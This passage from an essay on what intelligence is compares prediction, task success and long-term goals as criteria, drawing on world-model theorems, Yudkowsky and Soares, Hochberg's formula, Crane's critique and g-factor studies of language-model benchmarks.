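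A second theorem covers agents that only have to reach the right state immediately after their first action. Such an agent needs no world model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work. If pushing the door works better than pulling it, the agent should push, whether pushing opens the door 70 percent of the time or 20. The thermostat is similar, because it only chooses between on and off and never has to complete a long sequence of steps. A goal can therefore last a long time without requiring a world model.

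*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of the world. The theorem requires these agents to achieve more than half of the best possible chance of success. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons would always achieve at least half, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

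Cifuentes points out that, oddly, an agent might achieve a goal in the extended result without being able to tell, because the goals concern the real state of the world. If they concerned only what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same could achieve them perfectly while knowing nothing about the world. It would also predict its own observations perfectly, so it would get a perfect score on the prediction criterion unless the examiner adjusted for how simple those observations were. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent also had to be quick.

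Neither version covers a world in which some changes are permanent. A dead bacterium can't be revived, a pawn can't move backwards, and a coding agent can restore a deleted file only if someone kept a copy. In such a world, a mistake can end the pursuit of a long-term goal, so it would be useful to know how much of the theorem still holds there.

The proof also doesn't show that an agent uses the model that an observer can extract from its choices. Richens and colleagues say they make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Even so, their result is much stronger than a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the older theorem shows only that a good controller responds to each situation in a fixed way, which is also true of a heater that is always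 off.

### Why a good predictor need not act

The theorem holds in only one direction, because a system can predict accurately without acting, as a printed tide table and the weather model do. To turn predictions into actions, a system also needs a goal and a way to work out which action serves it. Some AI safety researchers see an advantage in prediction without action. They consider agents inherently unsafe, so they propose building passive oracles, systems that would only make predictions.

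A model and a goal are still not enough to succeed at a task. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can predict with certainty which position will follow each legal move, and may want very much to win, but will lose to any decent player. A chess engine's model of the board is no more accurate than the beginner's, but the engine is better at searching through possible moves and evaluating the positions they lead to.

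This limits how much the theorem supports the prediction criterion. A general agent must predict single steps accurately, but two agents that do so equally well can differ enormously in what they achieve. The engine can also predict who will win from a given position, which the beginner can't, and a defender of the criterion could cite this as a difference in prediction. But such predictions assume that the players are trying to win, so the examiner has to mention goals to explain what the engine is predicting.

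### Who sets the question

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contrast forecasters, who all face the same reality, with generals, who may want different outcomes. They call the destination a free parameter of steering, because it could be anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, any agent that pursues its goals without waste behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, which is a numerical rating of outcomes. An examiner can check the probabilities against what happens, but has no such check for the ratings. Real minds don't separate prediction from steering so cleanly. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they were probably sour, so its failure at steering distorts its prediction.

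They also rely on a special property of the log score. The total doesn't depend on how the examiner divides up the questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a blue sky a probability of 0.8 and dry ground a probability of 0.5, and treats the two as unrelated. If both happen, she loses 0.32 bits on the first question and 1 bit on the second, for a total of 1.32 bits. If the examiner instead asks a single question about whether both will happen, her probability is 0.4 and her loss is again 1.32 bits.

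Even when each forecast is graded objectively, an examiner can change the ranking by choosing different questions. Suppose Ann loses an average of 0.2 bits on each weather question and 1 bit on each football match, while Ben loses 0.6 and 0.7. On ten questions of each kind, Ann loses 12 bits and Ben 13, so Ann is the better predictor. If the examiner adds ten more matches, Ann loses 22 and Ben 20, so Ben is better. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight the examiner gives football.

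The same applies to the table of six systems. If it ranked them by how well they predict what a person in a kitchen will see, hear and feel next, the person would probably come first and the text predictor would do badly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the related point that different AI models may represent different parts of the world, at different levels of detail, depending on what is useful for predictions and decisions. What is useful depends on what the system is for, so the choice of what to predict already depends on a goal.

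A defender of the prediction criterion could avoid choosing which predictions to test by grading each system on everything it will observe, as Gamez tries to do. But what a system observes depends partly on what it does, so a person who stays in bed all day would face an easier test than one who travels. An examiner who made both follow the same itinerary would again be choosing which predictions to test.

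Steering is also easy to grade once the goal is fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that steers the board towards checkmate whatever a human opponent tries. Its success is easy to judge because the rules define a win. Their example of a narrow predictor, the stock market, is equally easy to judge because the question is a share's future price. Warren Buffett made 12 billion dollars in six years from an investment in Bank of America, but to do so he only had to judge one company better than the market did.

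The contrast is more convincing when nobody has fixed the question or the destination. Whatever question a forecaster chooses, the facts still determine the right answer, but nothing comparable determines the right destination. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that developers may be able to correct an AI system's mistaken predictions by giving it more data and computing power, but that these won't correct a goal the developers didn't intend.

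They also concede that difficult predictions require planning. A forecaster has to design experiments and decide which thoughts to think and in what order, and they count both as steering. The tide table needs no planning only because other people did it when they measured the tides and worked out the method. A forecaster who starts from nothing needs goals of her own, at least about what to find out next, so a hard enough test of prediction is partly a test of steering.

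### Hochberg's attempt to combine them

In *A Theory of Intelligences* (2024), the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg tries to join the two in one theory. He starts from the idea that intelligence is the resolution of uncertainty that produces a result or achieves a goal. He divides it into solving, which reduces uncertainty at each step, and planning, which chooses a good sequence of steps. In chess, solving means finding a good move now, and planning means seeing where a series of moves will lead.

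In simplified notation, his general formula is

I = U × (α + βA)

where U is the average share of the available information that the system gains at each step, adjusted for how much the step contributes to the goal. A compares the information available on the route it chose with the information on the best route. The weights α and β add up to 1, and a larger β makes planning more important.

Suppose two detectives work on the same case. The first learns 80 percent of what there is to learn from each lead, but follows leads only half as informative as the best ones, so U is 0.8 and A is 0.5. The second learns 60 percent from each lead and follows the best ones, so U is 0.6 and A is 1.

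| Weights | First detective | Second detective |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| α = 0.2, β = 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Either detective can therefore come first, depending on the weights. Hochberg concedes that any definition with several components has to weight them arbitrarily. He compares someone who uses a clever method but gets the wrong answer with someone who guesses and gets it right. A multiple-choice test gives the guesser the higher score, but an interviewer who asks for the reasoning will be more impressed by the one with the clever method. His revised version, *Towards a Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2025), leans towards the method, because a lucky guess leaves nothing to rely on later. It also gives prediction a larger role and calls the formulas indicators.

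The theory clarifies how the criteria relate, since a system can reduce uncertainty without getting closer to its goal. It works less well as a measure, because an examiner scoring a coding agent would have to know how much useful information each step offered and which route was best. Hochberg leaves particular systems and empirical methods to later work.

The theory is also very broad. Hochberg counts the formation of a crystal as a minimal kind of intelligence, because atoms go from disorder to order, and he includes natural selection too. He distinguishes crystals from living things, which can choose between alternatives and correct their errors. But the formula leaves out this distinction, even though the theory relies mostly on it to separate intelligent systems from others.

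### Crane's case against a scale

The philosopher Tim Crane would expect the problem with Hochberg's weights. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he argued that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational, which people use to judge how well someone has performed a mental task. Someone who thinks unintelligently is still thinking. He also argued that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover.

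Crane gives the example of someone who reasons poorly about mathematics but has sharp insight into other people. He says we call this emotional intelligence, and that whether the term applies depends heavily on context. Psychologists can define intelligence as performance on IQ tests, but he regards that as a narrow stipulation. He accepts that there are real questions about human mental capacities, but he denies that people, machines and animals all fall on a single scale, with the philosopher David Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom. He therefore also rejects the idea of superintelligence.

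The first step of this argument is weaker than its conclusion, because a concept can be evaluative and still allow measurement. "Good driver" is a judgement, but an insurer can count accidents per 100,000 miles and learn something important. Crane's point about context is more persuasive. A driver who is excellent on motorways may be terrible on ice, and counting accidents can't settle how much each kind of driving should matter.

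The table of six systems partly supports Crane. Nobody can rank the text predictor against the person without choosing a criterion. But a person ranks above a thermostat on all three criteria, and it would be strange to say that this ranking depends on context. Crane's argument is therefore more convincing against a complete ranking than against every comparison.

### Do the scores go together?

The best reply to Crane is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and proposed a single underlying factor, which he called g. Krakauer (2026) summarises the later evidence in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Researchers have found positive correlations across many tests, populations and cultures. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between people, typically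 accounts for 40 to 60 percent of that variation. With five tests, it would account for 20 percent if the scores were uncorrelated and 52 percent if every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.4.

This means IQ reflects more than an arbitrary choice of tests. Different sets of tests produce versions of g that correlate at more than 0.95, and g predicts job performance, education and health. But the correlations don't show that g is a single thing in the brain. Each test might draw on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use, or different abilities might help one another develop, as reading helps a child learn history. Either process would produce positive correlations without a single common cause.

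Even if the general factor in people had a single cause, it wouldn't provide a scale for all systems. Taller people tend to have longer arms and legs, so one number describes their size fairly well. That number works less well across species, because a gibbon has long arms and short legs, and an octopus has no meaningful height. Researchers have also reported a general factor in mice, but a factor within each species doesn't show how to compare a mouse with a person.

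AI systems seem to be a good test case, because thousands of models take the same written tests. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. Across the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, averaging 0.82. For the 19 models that took all five of his core tests, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation, much more than it does in people.

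Larger samples give lower but still high figures. Krakauer cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between tests in that study was 0.73, compared with 0.56 in an earlier study of 29 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

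These results don't establish that AI models have a general intelligence like Spearman's g, because later models are usually better at everything, and that alone can make scores on different tests correlate. Suppose two old models score 20 and 30 on a mathematics test, and 30 and 20 on a history test. Two new models score 70 and 80 in mathematics, and 80 and 70 in history. Within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at history, but across all four models the correlation between mathematics and history scores is 0.92. Psychologists avoid a similar mistake by comparing children of the same age. Krakauer adds that the models learn from overlapping collections of text and that developers work to improve scores on the same well-known tests.

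One remedy is to compare models from the same period. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.90 among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among those from the next six months, and 0.43 among those released later. The first component's share of the variation fell from 92 to 80 and then 64 percent. He suggests that models trained for long reasoning were diverging from those that mainly recall knowledge. This is plausible, but the last group contains only four models. With four models and four tests, the first component must account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are, so 64 percent is weak evidence, as Krakauer warns.

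Some abilities are negatively correlated once the general factor is accounted for. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that a single factor fitted a set of popular benchmarks well, but that a negative correlation remained between HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Learning what people usually say may raise a model's score on HellaSwag and lower its score on TruthfulQA.

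Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the common factor. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call it "achievement" rather than "intelligence", because the scores seem to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) cautions that the analogy with human testing is mathematical rather than cognitive. The researchers who tested the 156 models attribute the high correlations partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which may measure the same thing.

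The benchmarks in these studies all measure success at tasks, mostly short ones with written answers. Their scores could correlate perfectly with one another without showing whether a model keeps a goal for a month. To defend a single scale across the three criteria, researchers would have to score many systems from the same period on prediction, tasks and long-term goals, and check whether the scores correlate. Huang and colleagues did this for text prediction and short tasks and found a strong correlation, but their comparison can't be applied to a bacterium or a thermostat.

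Krakauer proposes replacing the single scale with several dimensions, so that different animals and machines can be good at different things. This suits the chess engine and the bacterium much better than ranking them on one scale does. But it gives up the single number that many people want from a measure of intelligence, so someone choosing between two systems must decide how much each dimension matters.
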